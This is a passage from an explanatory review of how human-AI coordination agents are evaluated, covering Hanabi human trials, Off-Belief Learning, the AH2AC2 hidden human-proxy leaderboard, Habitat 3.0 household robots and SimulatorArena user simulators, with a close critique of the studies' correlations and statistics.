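The result points in the same direction as the 2021 result, but the evidence is different. Participants rated each partner separately, and rating a partner higher is not quite the same as choosing it for the next game. The study also leaves the link between ratings and task performance to future research. People may have rated Rainbow poorly simply because they scored badly with it, whereas in 2021 they preferred SmartBot even though there was no detectable difference in score.

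Rainbow was also much less suited than Other-Play to playing with unfamiliar partners. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained Rainbow agents with various rule-based partners and found that most learned to play well only with partners they had trained with. A cross-play test might therefore have correctly predicted that people would find Rainbow difficult to play with, whereas Other-Play's high cross-play score did not indicate that people would find it difficult in 2021.

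The questionnaires could help researchers compare future agents in more detail than a single preference question, but the overall teaming score can hide differences between agents. People rated their own contribution at about 4.6 with either partner, perhaps because Hanabi forces everyone to cooperate or because people tend to judge themselves kindly. Including these ratings in the overall score shrinks the gap between Piers and Rainbow to 1.0 point, compared with 1.6 for ratings of the team as a whole and 1.5 for ratings of the partner's contribution. Attig and colleagues recommend reporting the three parts separately.

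## Hanabi, 2025: which machine-only measurements predict how people rate a partner

The 2021 trial compared only two agents, too few to show which simulated tests predict people's opinions. In 2025, Siu and colleagues tested eight agents with 241 people. They measured how each agent played with other programs, asked people to rate the agents as partners, and calculated how closely each measurement correlated with the ratings. Most of the correlations were weak, partly because of how the researchers calculated them. But the calculation method does not explain why inter-algorithm cross-play ranked two poorly rated agents at the top.

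### The agents and the trial

Three of the agents did not learn: the rule-based SmartBot and HolmesBot, and RandomBot, which picks its moves at random. The other five learned by reinforcement learning. Their training methods include Other-Play, Off-Belief Learning (described below), and Any-Play, which came after Other-Play and is also meant for play with unfamiliar partners.

Every pair of agents played 125 games. In the human trial, each person played four games with one randomly chosen agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were. The first game with each agent counted as practice and was left out of the analysis. Participants received $5 plus $1 for each point of their average score.

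After each set of games, participants rated the agent on seven-point scales. The main outcome is a teamwork rating from 0 to 35, the sum of six of the answers. These cover the quality of the teamwork, how well the person and the agent understood each other's intentions (two questions), trust, predictability, and whether the team would do well in future. At the end, participants also said which of their two agents they preferred, but the correlations use the teamwork rating. Each person gave two ratings, for a total of 482, or about 60 per agent.

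### What the researchers measured without people

Three of the measurements are average scores: self-play, intra-algorithm cross-play (with agents from separate runs of the same method) and inter-algorithm cross-play (with agents made by other methods). The others describe how an agent behaves.

Action entropy measures how varied an agent's actions are. If p(a) is the share of its turns on which the agent takes action a, the entropy is

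H = −Σ p(a) log p(a).

An agent that discards on every turn has zero entropy, while one that spreads its turns evenly over many actions has high entropy, whether or not the actions make sense.

Instantaneous coordination measures how much an agent's action reveals about what its partner does next. It is the mutual information between the agent's action a and the partner's next action b:

I = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

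If the partner acts the same way whatever the agent does, p(a, b) equals p(a) p(b) and the result is zero. If the partner always plays a card after one kind of hint and discards after another, the result is high. A private convention between two programs can produce a high value as easily as a convention that people would recognise.

The remaining measurements count moves that are plainly good or bad given what the agent knows about its cards:

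- discarding a card that it knows is playable
- playing a card that it knows is unplayable
- playing a card that it knows is playable.

The table gives the correlation of each measurement with the teamwork rating. For comparison, it includes the score that people achieved with the agents.

| Measurement | With RandomBot | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous coordination | 0.517 | 0.332 |
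| Self-play score | 0.447 | 0.168 |
| Inter-algorithm cross-play score | 0.370 | 0.047 |
| Intra-algorithm cross-play score | Not available | 0.234 |
| Action entropy | −0.086 | 0.301 |
| Discards of known playable cards | −0.447 | −0.200 |
| Plays of known unplayable cards | 0.332 | 0.058 |
| Plays of known playable cards | 0.421 | 0.166 |
| Score with people | 0.350 | 0.203 |

Instantaneous coordination has the highest figure in both columns, but the researchers gave it an advantage by fitting a curve to it and a straight line to every other measurement. A flexible curve can fit almost any pattern in seven or eight points. Intra-algorithm cross-play covers only the five learned agents, so its 0.234 is not strictly comparable with the figures that cover seven agents.

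### One very bad agent

RandomBot got the lowest ratings and plays badly with any partner, so including it makes most performance measurements look useful for predicting people's ratings. Without it, the correlation between ratings and self-play falls by more than half, and the correlation for inter-algorithm cross-play almost disappears.

Machine translation researchers have the same problem when they check automatic quality metrics against human judgments of several translation systems. One terrible system can make every metric look good. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) gives an English–German example in which all the metrics correlated above 0.97 with human scores when the sample included the most extreme outlier. With the outliers removed, some metrics were usually much better than others.

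Excluding the outlier can also mislead. Among the seven other agents, action entropy has one of the best correlations with people's ratings, but the sign reverses when RandomBot is included. RandomBot must therefore combine varied actions with low ratings, so a developer who chose agents by entropy would risk choosing a similar agent. *Tangled up in BLEU* also warns that if a metric wrongly gives an outlier a high score, removing the outlier hides the mistake.

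Another distortion is that, with RandomBot included, agents that more often played known unplayable cards got better ratings. Siu and colleagues suggest that very weak agents lose so early that they have few chances to make this mistake. A low rate can therefore mean that an agent avoids the mistake or that it loses early.

### Off-Belief Learning and the failure of cross-play

Other-Play and Any-Play had the best inter-algorithm cross-play scores of the eight agents, but people gave both low ratings. Agents trained by Off-Belief Learning received some of the highest ratings, although one of them, OBL4, ranked only fourth in inter-algorithm cross-play. People also scored higher with the Off-Belief Learning agents than with Other-Play or Any-Play, so the cross-play scores mispredicted both team scores and ratings.

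Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) designed off-belief learning to stop agents from developing private conventions. For example, when a partner points out a green card, the player learns that the card is green. Whether the hint also means "play this card" depends on a convention that a stranger may not share.

Off-Belief Learning separates the past from the future. When the agent interprets earlier moves, it assumes that a fixed policy π₀ made them. When it plans ahead, it assumes that everyone will follow π₁, the policy it is learning. The value of a situation, given everything player i has seen so far (τⁱ), is

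V(τⁱ) = the average of V^π₁(τ) over the possible histories τ that fit τⁱ, weighted by their probability under π₀.

At level 1, π₀ chooses moves at random. A random player's hints reveal nothing about its intentions, so the agent learns to use only their literal information. It still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on them. During training, the program samples hidden cards that fit the evidence, assuming π₀ made the earlier moves. It then plays the next moves with those cards and learns from the result.

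Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light, which doesn't affect the score, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Self-play agents use the light as a code. When agents from separate training runs play together, their codes match about half the time, and the team gets 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. The level-1 agents remove the barrier and always get 5.

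Level 2 repeats the training with the level-1 policy as π₀. The agent now assumes that its partner made its past moves for sensible reasons, for example that it tended to hint at useful cards. Each further level builds on the one before. In theory, separate training runs from the same starting policy should produce the same agent. In Hanabi they nearly did, with level-1 agents averaging 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in intra-algorithm cross-play.

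*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) shows how the released agents' play changes from level to level. For each played card, it calculates how often the play would fail if the player relied only on the literal content of hints and the visible cards, then compares this with how often the cards actually failed.

| Players | Expected failures from literal information | Actual failures |
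|---|---|---|
| OBL1 with itself | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| OBL4 with itself | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| Pairs of people | 31.4% | 5.3% |

OBL4 plays many cards that look risky from the literal information but are almost always playable. Pairs of people on an online Hanabi site did this even more. Both seem to infer something from the partner's choice of hint. This may help explain why people liked Off-Belief Learning agents, but Fukushima and colleagues did not pair these agents with people. An agent with private conventions could also make many plays that look risky but usually succeed, so the resemblance does not establish that the agents and the people read hints in the same way.

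The 2021 paper already included tests that favoured Off-Belief Learning. The table gives average scores for Other-Play and the level-4 agents with four kinds of partner. Rank Bot is an Other-Play agent that mostly uses number hints to tell its partner to play a card. Color Bot was trained to use colour hints instead.

| Partner | Other-Play | OBL level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained agent, same method | 21.77 | 23.76 |
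| Rank Bot | 22.81 | 14.46 |
| Color Bot | 4.05 | 21.78 |
| Clone of human players | 8.55 | 16.76 |

Hu and colleagues predicted from results with a clone of human players that Off-Belief Learning would do much better than Other-Play with real people. The 2025 trial supports the prediction. The clone and intra-algorithm cross-play both ranked the two methods correctly, but one correctly ranked pair is weak evidence for either test.

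The results with Rank Bot and Color Bot show that the choice of partners can easily reverse the ranking. An average over other methods favours Other-Play if the pool contains enough agents with similar conventions. This could have happened in 2025 if Other-Play and Any-Play did well together, raising each other's averages.

### Predicting one person's rating and ranking the agents

The correlations in the 2025 study show how well a measurement predicts the rating that one person gives one agent. They don't show whether the measurement puts the agents in the right order, which is what a developer wants to know.

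Each machine-only measurement has only eight values, one per agent. The ratings also vary between people who played with the same agent, because of differences in their skill, taste and luck with the cards. No number attached to the agent can predict that variation. If ρ is the correlation between a measurement and the agents' average ratings, and s is the share of the variance in ratings that lies between agents, the correlation with individual ratings is

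r = ρ√s.

If differences between agents account for 25% of the variance, √s is 0.5. A measurement that predicted every agent's average perfectly would then have a correlation of only 0.5 with the individual ratings, and a correlation of 0.4 with those ratings would correspond to 0.8 with the averages. A measurement can therefore have a low r and still rank the agents well.

Research on automatic text evaluation treats the two questions separately. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) defines a sample-level correlation, which compares scores for the outputs on each task and averages the results, and a system-level correlation, which averages each system's scores and then compares the systems. These correlations can differ greatly. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) describes metrics that correlate poorly with human judgments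 of single answers, even though several metrics have shown high correlations at the system level.

The published figures are enough for a rough check on the Hanabi results. No measurement with one value per agent can have a correlation above √s, whatever curve the researchers fit to it. Since instantaneous coordination reached 0.517 with RandomBot and 0.332 without it, agents must account for at least 27% of the variance in the first case and 11% in the second. Dividing the other correlations by 0.332 then gives the highest values they could have had with the average ratings of the seven non-random agents:

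- about 0.91 for action entropy
- about 0.60, in the negative direction, for discards of known playable cards
- about 0.51 for self-play
- about 0.14 for inter-algorithm cross-play.

These are upper limits, and the true values are lower if agents account for more of the variance. Action entropy could have tracked the average ratings closely, and self-play could have been a moderately useful predictor. Inter-algorithm cross-play falls short of that even at its upper limit, so its poor result reflects a real failure to predict these agents' ratings.

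A developer who picked the agent with the best self-play score would have chosen OBL4, which was in the group that people rated highly. This would have been a good choice despite the low correlation of 0.168, but partly a lucky one. In Hu and colleagues' own tests, Other-Play scored slightly higher than OBL4 in self-play, 24.14 to 24.10, so a developer using those figures would have picked an agent that people rated low.

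The agents' average ratings are uncertain too, since each comes from about 60 people. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that noise in human scores keeps the measured correlation below 1 even for a perfect metric.

The study's p-values, most of them below 0.001, overstate the certainty of its results because they were calculated as if each rating were independent evidence about a measurement. For example, the p-value of 0.060 for action entropy is what a correlation of −0.086 gives with 482 independent data points. Moulton (1990), in *An Illustration of a Pitfall in Estimating the Effects of Aggregate Variables*, described this mistake in economics, where researchers used facts about a whole industry or region to explain outcomes for individuals. People in the same group share other influences, so the usual calculation makes the estimates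 look too precise.

The Hanabi study groups ratings by agent. Recruiting another thousand participants would make each agent's average rating more precise, but it would not add agents on which to test a measurement. With only eight agents, a measurement's correlation with the average ratings has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and correcting for testing many measurements would raise that threshold.

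### Is a score with programs a better guide than a score with people?

The score people achieved with an agent predicted their ratings of it less well than some scores from games between programs did. Siu and colleagues call this perhaps their most surprising result, and they conclude that an agent's average score with other AI is more useful to a developer than its average score with people.

The data do not support that conclusion. Each human score in this analysis is one participant's average over three games, compared with that participant's rating, rather than an agent's average across people. A score from three games of Hanabi depends heavily on the deal and the person's skill, while the self-play score is the agent's average over many more games. A fair comparison would first average the human scores for each agent, then test whether those averages or the self-play scores better predict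 the agents' average ratings.

Self-play's advantage over the human score also depends on including RandomBot. With RandomBot, self-play has a correlation of 0.447 and the human score has 0.350. Without it, self-play falls to 0.168, below the human score's 0.203. Intra-algorithm cross-play has a higher correlation than the human score, at 0.234, but only in a calculation that leaves out the rule-based agents.

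People's scores with a partner were only weakly linked to how they rated it, even among people who were paid by the point. The 2021 trial found much the same.

### Obvious mistakes

People may judge a partner by its worst moves. During the games, participants could press a button marked "Partner's Last Move was Questionable", which did not affect the agent. Of the presses after a discard, 13% were for a card that the agent had enough information to identify as playable. Of the presses after a played card, 43% were for a card that the agent had enough information to identify as unplayable. In games between programs, nearly all the agents rarely made such moves.

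This is good evidence that people notice these mistakes, but it does not show how much each one lowers the rating. The researchers do not compare the presses with the number of such moves that people let pass, and most presses after a discard also had some other cause. In Attig and colleagues' 2026 study, people's ratings of a partner's cooperativeness in Hanabi correlated at 0.67 to 0.84 with how competent it seemed and at 0.43 to 0.59 with how warm it seemed, which fits the idea that apparent competence matters. Each correlation is between two opinions of the same partner, so a general good or bad impression could explain part of it.

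Siu and colleagues report that each increase of one percentage point in the rate of discarding known playable cards lowers the teamwork rating by 9 points, about a quarter of the scale. But the agents in that calculation, which excluded RandomBot, made this mistake at rates between 0 and 0.5%, so the 9-point figure extrapolates to twice the range of the data. Within that range, the largest predicted difference is about 4.5 points.

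Including RandomBot, which makes this mistake much more often, lowers the slope to about 2.5 points per percentage point, so the steeper relationship evidently holds only over a limited range. Comparing seven agents also cannot establish that the discards caused the low ratings, since agents that make more of them may differ in many other ways.

The paper contrasts the 9-point drop with a gain of 1.21 points for each additional percentage point of known playable cards played, and suggests that people react more strongly to bad events than to good ones. However, the drop comes from the analysis without RandomBot, while the gain comes from the analysis with it. Without RandomBot, the gain is 0.64 points. The contrast also depends on the units, because one percentage point is a very large change for a mistake that most agents almost never make, but a small one for a good move that they make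 often. The correlations, which do not depend on the units, are similar in strength, at −0.200 for the bad discards and 0.166 for the good plays.

### SmartBot and Other-Play again

The 2025 trial also included the two agents from 2021, SmartBot and Other-Play. Siu and colleagues report that people gave them comparable teamwork ratings. Participants in 2021 clearly preferred SmartBot, so that preference did not reappear, at least in this measure. The 2025 ratings therefore do not largely support the earlier study, contrary to what Siu and colleagues say.

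One plausible reason is that the 2025 participants had less experience with Hanabi. Most participants in the 2021 trial were experts, and the experts were the ones who disliked Other-Play. In 2025, only 93 of the 241 participants rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more. If the players who object to Other-Play's hints are mainly experienced ones, a less experienced group would rate the two agents similarly, as the 2025 participants did.

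The two studies also collected opinions differently. In 2021, everyone played with both agents and compared them directly. In 2025, each person played with two of eight agents, which allows 28 possible pairs, so only about nine people would have played with both SmartBot and Other-Play. Most ratings of these two agents therefore come from people who rated only one of them. A direct comparison can reveal a preference that separate ratings miss, because it removes differences in how generously people use the scale.

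The high ratings for Off-Belief Learning are also evidence against any general claim that people prefer rule-based partners. Siu and colleagues conclude that learned agents can be more popular than rule-based ones. Rainbow's low ratings in 2026 do not support the claim, because it was poorly prepared for unfamiliar partners.

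## The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge: a hidden human proxy as the standard test

The 2025 Hanabi trial needed 241 people to compare eight agents, and testing a ninth would mean recruiting again. In the same year, Dizdarević and colleagues introduced the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2), which avoids new recruitment by testing every agent with the same human proxies, and publishes the scores on a leaderboard. "Ad hoc" means that the partners have not practised together. The organisers present good evidence that the proxies play like the people they imitate, but have not tested whether the proxies rank agents as people would.

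### From recorded games to a proxy

The proxies learned from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live, a website for Hanabi enthusiasts. The players follow the H-group conventions, a written collection of strategies, and combine the ones that suit their level. One convention is to hint only at cards that the team will eventually play.

Training starts with behaviour cloning, using a neural network with a memory of the game so far. Clones made this way are fragile. When the two-player clones played with their own copies, they scored zero, the score after three wrong plays, in 11% and 18% of games. The three-player clones, which had less than half as many games to learn from, scored zero in 76% and 66% of games.

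The second stage is reinforcement learning in self-play, which on its own would soon replace human conventions with private ones. To prevent this, the organisers minimise a combined loss:

L = (1 − λ) · L_RL + λ · D_KL(π_clone ‖ π_proxy)

L_RL is the ordinary training loss, which rewards high scores. D_KL measures how far the proxy's move probabilities have drifted from the clone's. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. The organisers set λ to 0.2 and 0.3 for the two-player proxies, and to 0.1 and 0.15 for the three-player ones.

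A separate experiment tested the effect of λ. A two-player clone predicted 67% of human moves in games it had not seen. After reinforcement learning with λ = 0, the agent predicted only 33% and played badly with the clone. With λ = 0.2, it predicted 63% and never scored zero in 5,000 self-play games. With λ = 0.7, it predicted 67% but scored zero in 113 games. A proxy therefore has to predict human moves slightly less accurately to become a reliable partner.

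### Why the organisers keep the proxies secret

An entrant who could download the proxies could train an agent to exploit their habits, as agents can with a clone in Overcooked. The organisers therefore run the proxies on their own server. They also release only 3,079 of the recorded games and withhold most of the rest, because anyone with the full set could build a close copy of the proxies. The small release also encourages methods that need little human data. Entrants register their experiment in advance and receive a key for a single evaluation, with 1,000 games for each number of players.

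A hidden proxy avoids problems with human tests, which Dizdarević and colleagues describe as "often costly, inconsistent, and hard to repeat". The Overcooked trials that ranked COLE and MEP in opposite orders support this description. On the leaderboard, every agent plays with the same partners, and nobody can keep adjusting an agent until it scores well.

Hiding the proxies does not correct their errors, however. If they misread a kind of hint that people understand, every agent that uses that kind of hint loses points.

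### How closely the proxies resemble people

The table compares the two proxies for each number of players with the clones they started from.

| Measure | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Clones' self-play scores | 19.6 and 19.0 | 5.2 and 7.3 |
| Proxies' self-play scores | 22.6 and 23.0 | 20.9 and 21.2 |
| Average score in the human games | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| Human moves that the proxies predicted | 63% and 63% | 43% and 44% |
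| Human moves among the proxies' likeliest fifth | 95% and 95% | 87% and 88% |

The two-player proxies score about as well as the recorded players, and the three-player proxies score about two points less. An accuracy of 63% in predicting moves understates how well the proxies imitate people, because a Hanabi player often has several sensible moves. The move the player actually made was among the proxies' four most likely choices, out of 20, 95% of the time.

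The organisers also compared two averages that describe playing style. The first is how much a player knows about the cards it plays, from 0 (neither colour nor number) to 1 (both). It was 0.44 for people in the two-player recordings and 0.43 and 0.44 for the proxies. The second is how often a player gives a hint when it has a token to spend, which was 47% for people and 45% and 48% for the proxies. Players with different conventions could share both averages, so this is weaker evidence than the move predictions.

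The organisers checked one proxy game move by move and judged that 88% of the moves followed H-group conventions. In three of the other moves, a proxy did not play a blue 3 that its partner had already signalled.

All this evidence concerns games like the recorded ones, which went unusually well. The lowest score in the two-player training set is 1, so it contains no game that a team lost through three wrong plays. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) reports an average score of 23.45 for the released two-player games, compared with 18.52 in a separate collection from the same website. An agent with unfamiliar habits will often lead the proxies into bad positions that the recordings hardly cover. The proxies' moves there depend on how the clone extrapolates and on self-play, and nobody has compared them with people's moves.

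### The first leaderboard

The organisers tested nine baseline agents, six of which used none of the released human games. The language model DeepSeek-R1 chose moves from a written description of the game, and one version also had an explanation of the H-group conventions.

| Agent | Trained on released human games | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | No | 21.04 | Not tested |
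| Best response to a clone | Yes | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | No | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | No | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone with regularised reinforcement learning | Yes | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | No | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with conventions | No | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | Yes | 2.12 | 3.31 |

Off-Belief Learning, which trains agents not to rely on private conventions, beat every method that used the released games. The organisers had no trained three-player version to test.

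The baseline result shows only that these methods do poorly with about a thousand games. Human data may still be useful. When the organisers trained a best response with a clone built from the entire dataset, it scored 22.59 in the two-player game, above Off-Belief Learning. That agent had an advantage, since its practice partner and the proxies learned from the same recordings.

The agents' ranking depends heavily on the number of players. For the eight agents tested in both settings, the Spearman correlation between the two columns is −0.05. DeepSeek-R1 accounts for much of the disagreement, and it played only 100 evaluation games. Without its two versions, the correlation is 0.49.

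The ranking also depends on whether the leaderboard uses the mean or the median score. Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play have nearly the same two-player mean, but Other-Play has a median of 19 and Fictitious Co-Play 16. Other-Play must have had many good games and many that scored zero or close to it. A person might well prefer one agent's pattern of scores to the other's, but the leaderboard does not measure preference.

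### Nobody has checked the ranking against people

Dizdarević and colleagues did not have people play with any of the agents on the leaderboard, so they could not compare the proxies' ranking with a human one. They write that the "ultimate validation" of the proxies requires games with people and leave it to future work. The trial they propose would compare how people fare with a proxy and with another person. That would be a better test of how closely the proxies resemble people, but testing whether the proxies rank agents correctly would require people to play with several of the ranked agents.

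A proxy can play much like people and still rank agents incorrectly. The organisers measured how well the proxies predicted moves in games between people, who mostly understood each other. The ranking depends on how the proxies respond to agents, many of which give hints that no H-group player would give. A proxy could predict people's moves well in games between people but poorly in games with these agents.

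The proxies' ranking has one outside check, which covers a single pair of agents. In the 2025 trial, people scored higher with Off-Belief Learning agents than with Other-Play agents. The proxies also scored higher with Off-Belief Learning, by 21.04 to 13.91, but an ordinary clone had already ranked this pair correctly in 2021.

### A second stand-in gives a different order

Another program that follows H-group conventions ranks some agents very differently. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write Hanabi-playing programs and improve them through self-play tests. Some of the models received a description of basic H-group conventions. The researchers also trained hybrid agents, neural networks that learn from self-play while partly imitating one of these programs.

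They tested all the agents with the AH2AC2 proxies and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which the Hanabi community wrote to play by the H-group conventions. Here are five of the 14 results.

| Agent | With AH2AC2 proxies | With Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, based on a GPT-6 Astra program | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 program, no conventions given | 19.34 | 14.87 |
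| Claude Fable 5.1 program, conventions given | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Self-play with extra randomness | 11.64 | 4.41 |

The two hybrid agents take the top two places with both the proxies and the bot, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.67 over all 14 agents. But level-4 Off-Belief Learning ranks third with the proxies and twelfth with the bot. A developer choosing between it and the Claude program with knowledge of the conventions would pick a different agent depending on which ranking they used.

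The bot probably interprets every hint by its rules, so it makes mistakes with a partner that does not follow them. The proxies consider the whole game so far, which may let them recognise that a partner plays differently. Real players might make the same mistakes as the bot or recognise the difference, depending on their experience and patience. Chirra and colleagues did not run a human trial, and they warn against treating their results as evidence of effective coordination with people in real-world settings.

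Their results give another reason to distrust cross-play between agents made by the same method. Of all 14 agents, the one trained by self-play with extra randomness had the highest cross-play score of this kind, 24.43, and the lowest score with the AH2AC2 proxies.

### Human-regularised agents and players of different skill

In the earlier paper *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested agents built with similar methods with real people. They trained a clone on about 235,000 games from the board game website BoardGameArena. Those games averaged 15.88 points, far below the 23.09 average in the AH2AC2 recordings.

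They compared two agents that both used the clone. One was a plain best response to it. The other, piKL3, keeps closer to human play. Its central idea is to choose an action a with probability

P(a) ∝ π_clone(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ),

where π_clone(a) is the probability that the clone would choose the action, and Q(a) is the score that a search through possible continuations predicts for it. A large λ keeps the agent close to human habits, while a small one favours the highest predicted score.

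The researchers used this rule with several values of λ to simulate players of different strengths. They then trained an agent as a best response to those players, with a penalty for moves that people rarely make. During real games, the agent also searches ahead to avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

In the first trial, 56 people each played one game with a human expert and one with each agent, without knowing which partner was which. The experts had all played Hanabi for more than 500 hours.

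| Participants | Human expert | Best response to clone | piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Experts (14) | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The difference between the two agents is not statistically significant, and most of it comes from a single game. The average and standard error for the two newcomers imply that one scored 20 with piKL3 and the other scored 0. Without the newcomers, both agents average about 17.4.

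The best partner appears to depend on the player's skill. Experts scored highest with another expert, while beginners and intermediate players scored lowest with an expert. Each group is small, but the result matters for AH2AC2 because its proxies imitate people who know the H-group conventions. A leaderboard that ranks agents correctly for those players may not do so for beginners.

In a second trial, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 over 111 games with the plain best response. They reached the maximum score in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the best response. The published p-values, 0.097 for average scores and 0.058 for maximum-score rates, match a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would roughly double them. piKL3 may be the better partner for experts, but these results do not establish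 that.

Neither trial tests a proxy's ranking, because the researchers do not report scores for both agents with the same simulated partner. The plain best response scored 23.19 with the clone it had trained with. That clone scored 19.72 with a copy of itself, so Hu and colleagues suspected that the agent had learned to exploit the clone's flaws. They left out agents trained without human data, such as Off-Belief Learning, partly because those scored only about 16 with a similar clone. So no trial with people has compared the two methods at the top of the AH2AC2 leaderboard, Off-Belief Learning and a best response to a clone.

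The trials also show why the organisers wanted an alternative. Each participant in the first trial received a gift card worth $40 or $80, and the experts were on paid standby. That trial produced 56 games per partner, with a standard error of about 1.3 points for each agent's average. Over 1,000 games with a proxy, the standard error would be about 0.3 if scores varied as much. A proxy can distinguish agents that a trial of this size cannot, but playing more games with it does not bring its ranking any closer to the human ranking.

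### What people read into a hint

Fukushima and colleagues' September 2026 comparison of literal and actual failure rates also suggests what a simulated partner has to get right. Suppose hints have narrowed a card to a red or blue 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the next cards needed are the red 2 and the blue 4. If eight unseen copies fit the hints and three of them are playable, the literal chance that playing the card fails is 5/8. The "convention gap" is the average literal chance of failure minus the actual failure rate. A large gap shows that the partner's choices conveyed more than the literal content of the hints.

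The researchers analysed games between pairs of people on hanab.live, games from an earlier study in which people played with three rule-based agents, and simulated games between rule-based programs.

| Whose plays | Partner | Expected failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Another person | 31.4% | 5.3% |
| People | Full | 38.5% | 14.4% |
| People | Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% |
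| People | Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% |
| Rule-based programs | Rule-based program | 8.0% | 8.6% |

Full and Intentional choose hints to prompt a particular action from the person. Outer mainly supplies missing facts about cards, and people failed about twice as often with it, although their plays looked similarly risky. The difference also appeared when the researchers compared games that the same people played with different agents.

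The clearest contrast is in plays of cards that no hint had pointed to. With a human partner, people failed on 22% of these plays, compared with the 69% predicted from the literal information. With an agent, they failed on 84%, compared with a predicted 72%. One plausible explanation is that people inferred a meaning the agent had not intended. The two groups played on different websites, so differences between the players may also have contributed.

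Games between rule-based programs would not reveal this problem, because 82% of their plays carried no risk given the literal information. The AH2AC2 proxies should reveal it better, because they learned from people who use conventions and, like those people, often play cards without knowing both the colour and the number. But Fukushima and colleagues did not measure the proxies' convention gap.

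The researchers also collected 1,055 completed two-player games from hanab.live in February 2026, and 457 of them included moves by known bots. If the older games used to build AH2AC2's proxies also include bot moves, the proxies partly imitate programs. The move-prediction test would not reveal this, because its games come from the same recordings.

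## Household robots and language assistants: simulated people outside the two games

Developers also use simulated people to test household robots and language assistants, but few of these studies also test several agents with real people. A 2023 robot study used human participants to compare two agents, and a 2025 study of language assistants used them to compare nine. In the largest study, from 2026, 451 people talked to a single agent.

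### Two robots in a simulated home

*Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulated home where a robot tidies up with a humanoid, an animated human figure that either a program or a person can control. The pair had to move two objects to new places in a house the robot had not seen. The robot had the objects' locations and destinations. It could sense the humanoid's distance and direction, but not its actions or intentions.

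The researchers trained six robot policies that differed only in their practice partners. People later worked with two of them:

- Learn-Single practised with one humanoid, which was learning at the same time.
- Plan-Pop3 practised with three programmed humanoids, which moved either one object or both.

One measure was the success rate, the share of episodes in which both objects reached their places in time. The other was relative efficiency, which compares the team with the humanoid working alone:

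relative efficiency = 100% × (steps needed alone) / (steps needed with the robot)

A team that finishes in half the steps scores 200%.

In the automated test, each robot worked with ten programmed humanoids, and about a third of them had been used in its training. In the human trial, 30 people controlled the humanoid with a mouse and keyboard. Each person did ten episodes alone and ten with each robot.

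| Measure | Learn-Single | Plan-Pop3 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with programmed humanoids | 51% | About 72% |
| Relative efficiency with programmed humanoids | 106% | About 102% |
| Success rate with people | 100% | 100% |
| Relative efficiency with people | 134% | 123% |
| Share of objects the robot moved, with people | 36% | 44% |

Puig and colleagues conclude that the automated test "can give an indication of the relative ordering" of robots with real people. The robots ranked in the same order with real people as in the automated test, both by efficiency and by the share of the work they did. But this is weak evidence, because there were only two robots and the difference in steps (937 for Learn-Single and 1,015 for Plan-Pop3) was not statistically significant. The automated test's two main measures also ranked the robots in opposite orders, so one of them was bound to match the human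 result.

The success rate was probably misleading because people adapted to the robot. They worked out which object it was going for and changed their own plans, or moved out of its way. Learn-Single had sped up some of the programmed humanoids a lot and slowed others down, which suggests that it suited only certain partners. People prevented the failures, so the two robots differed only in speed. People also compensated for rigid agents in the 2019 Overcooked trial.

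None of these measures shows which robot people would prefer. Plan-Pop3 did more of the tidying but the job took longer, so people could have preferred either robot.

### Tutors and writing assistants

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can stand in for the user of a language assistant. They collected 909 conversations between 107 crowd workers and nine assistants, all models from 2024 or earlier.

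In the tutoring task, each person chose a maths problem, worked on it with the assistant and submitted an answer. In the document task, people chose a topic for an email, a blog post or a piece of creative writing. They answered at least six questions about what they wanted to say, then developed the text with the assistant. After both tasks, people rated the interaction from 1 to 10, and in the document task they also rated the finished text.

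GPT-4o then played the user. When it knew only the task, it wrote long, polite messages, averaging about 90 words in tutoring, compared with 16 for real students. The researchers therefore added a profile, which GPT-4o extracted from the real user's conversation. A profile could cover:

- what the user knew or wanted, such as how well a student understood each concept or what tone a writer preferred
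- how the user wrote, including grammar mistakes and mathematical notation
- how the user interacted, including message length, requests for clarification and reactions to corrections.

The interaction part of the profile worked best alone for tutoring, where it cut the average message to 24 words, while the full profile worked best for documents. A later version of GPT-4o read each simulated conversation and rated the assistant on the same ten-point scale that the people used.

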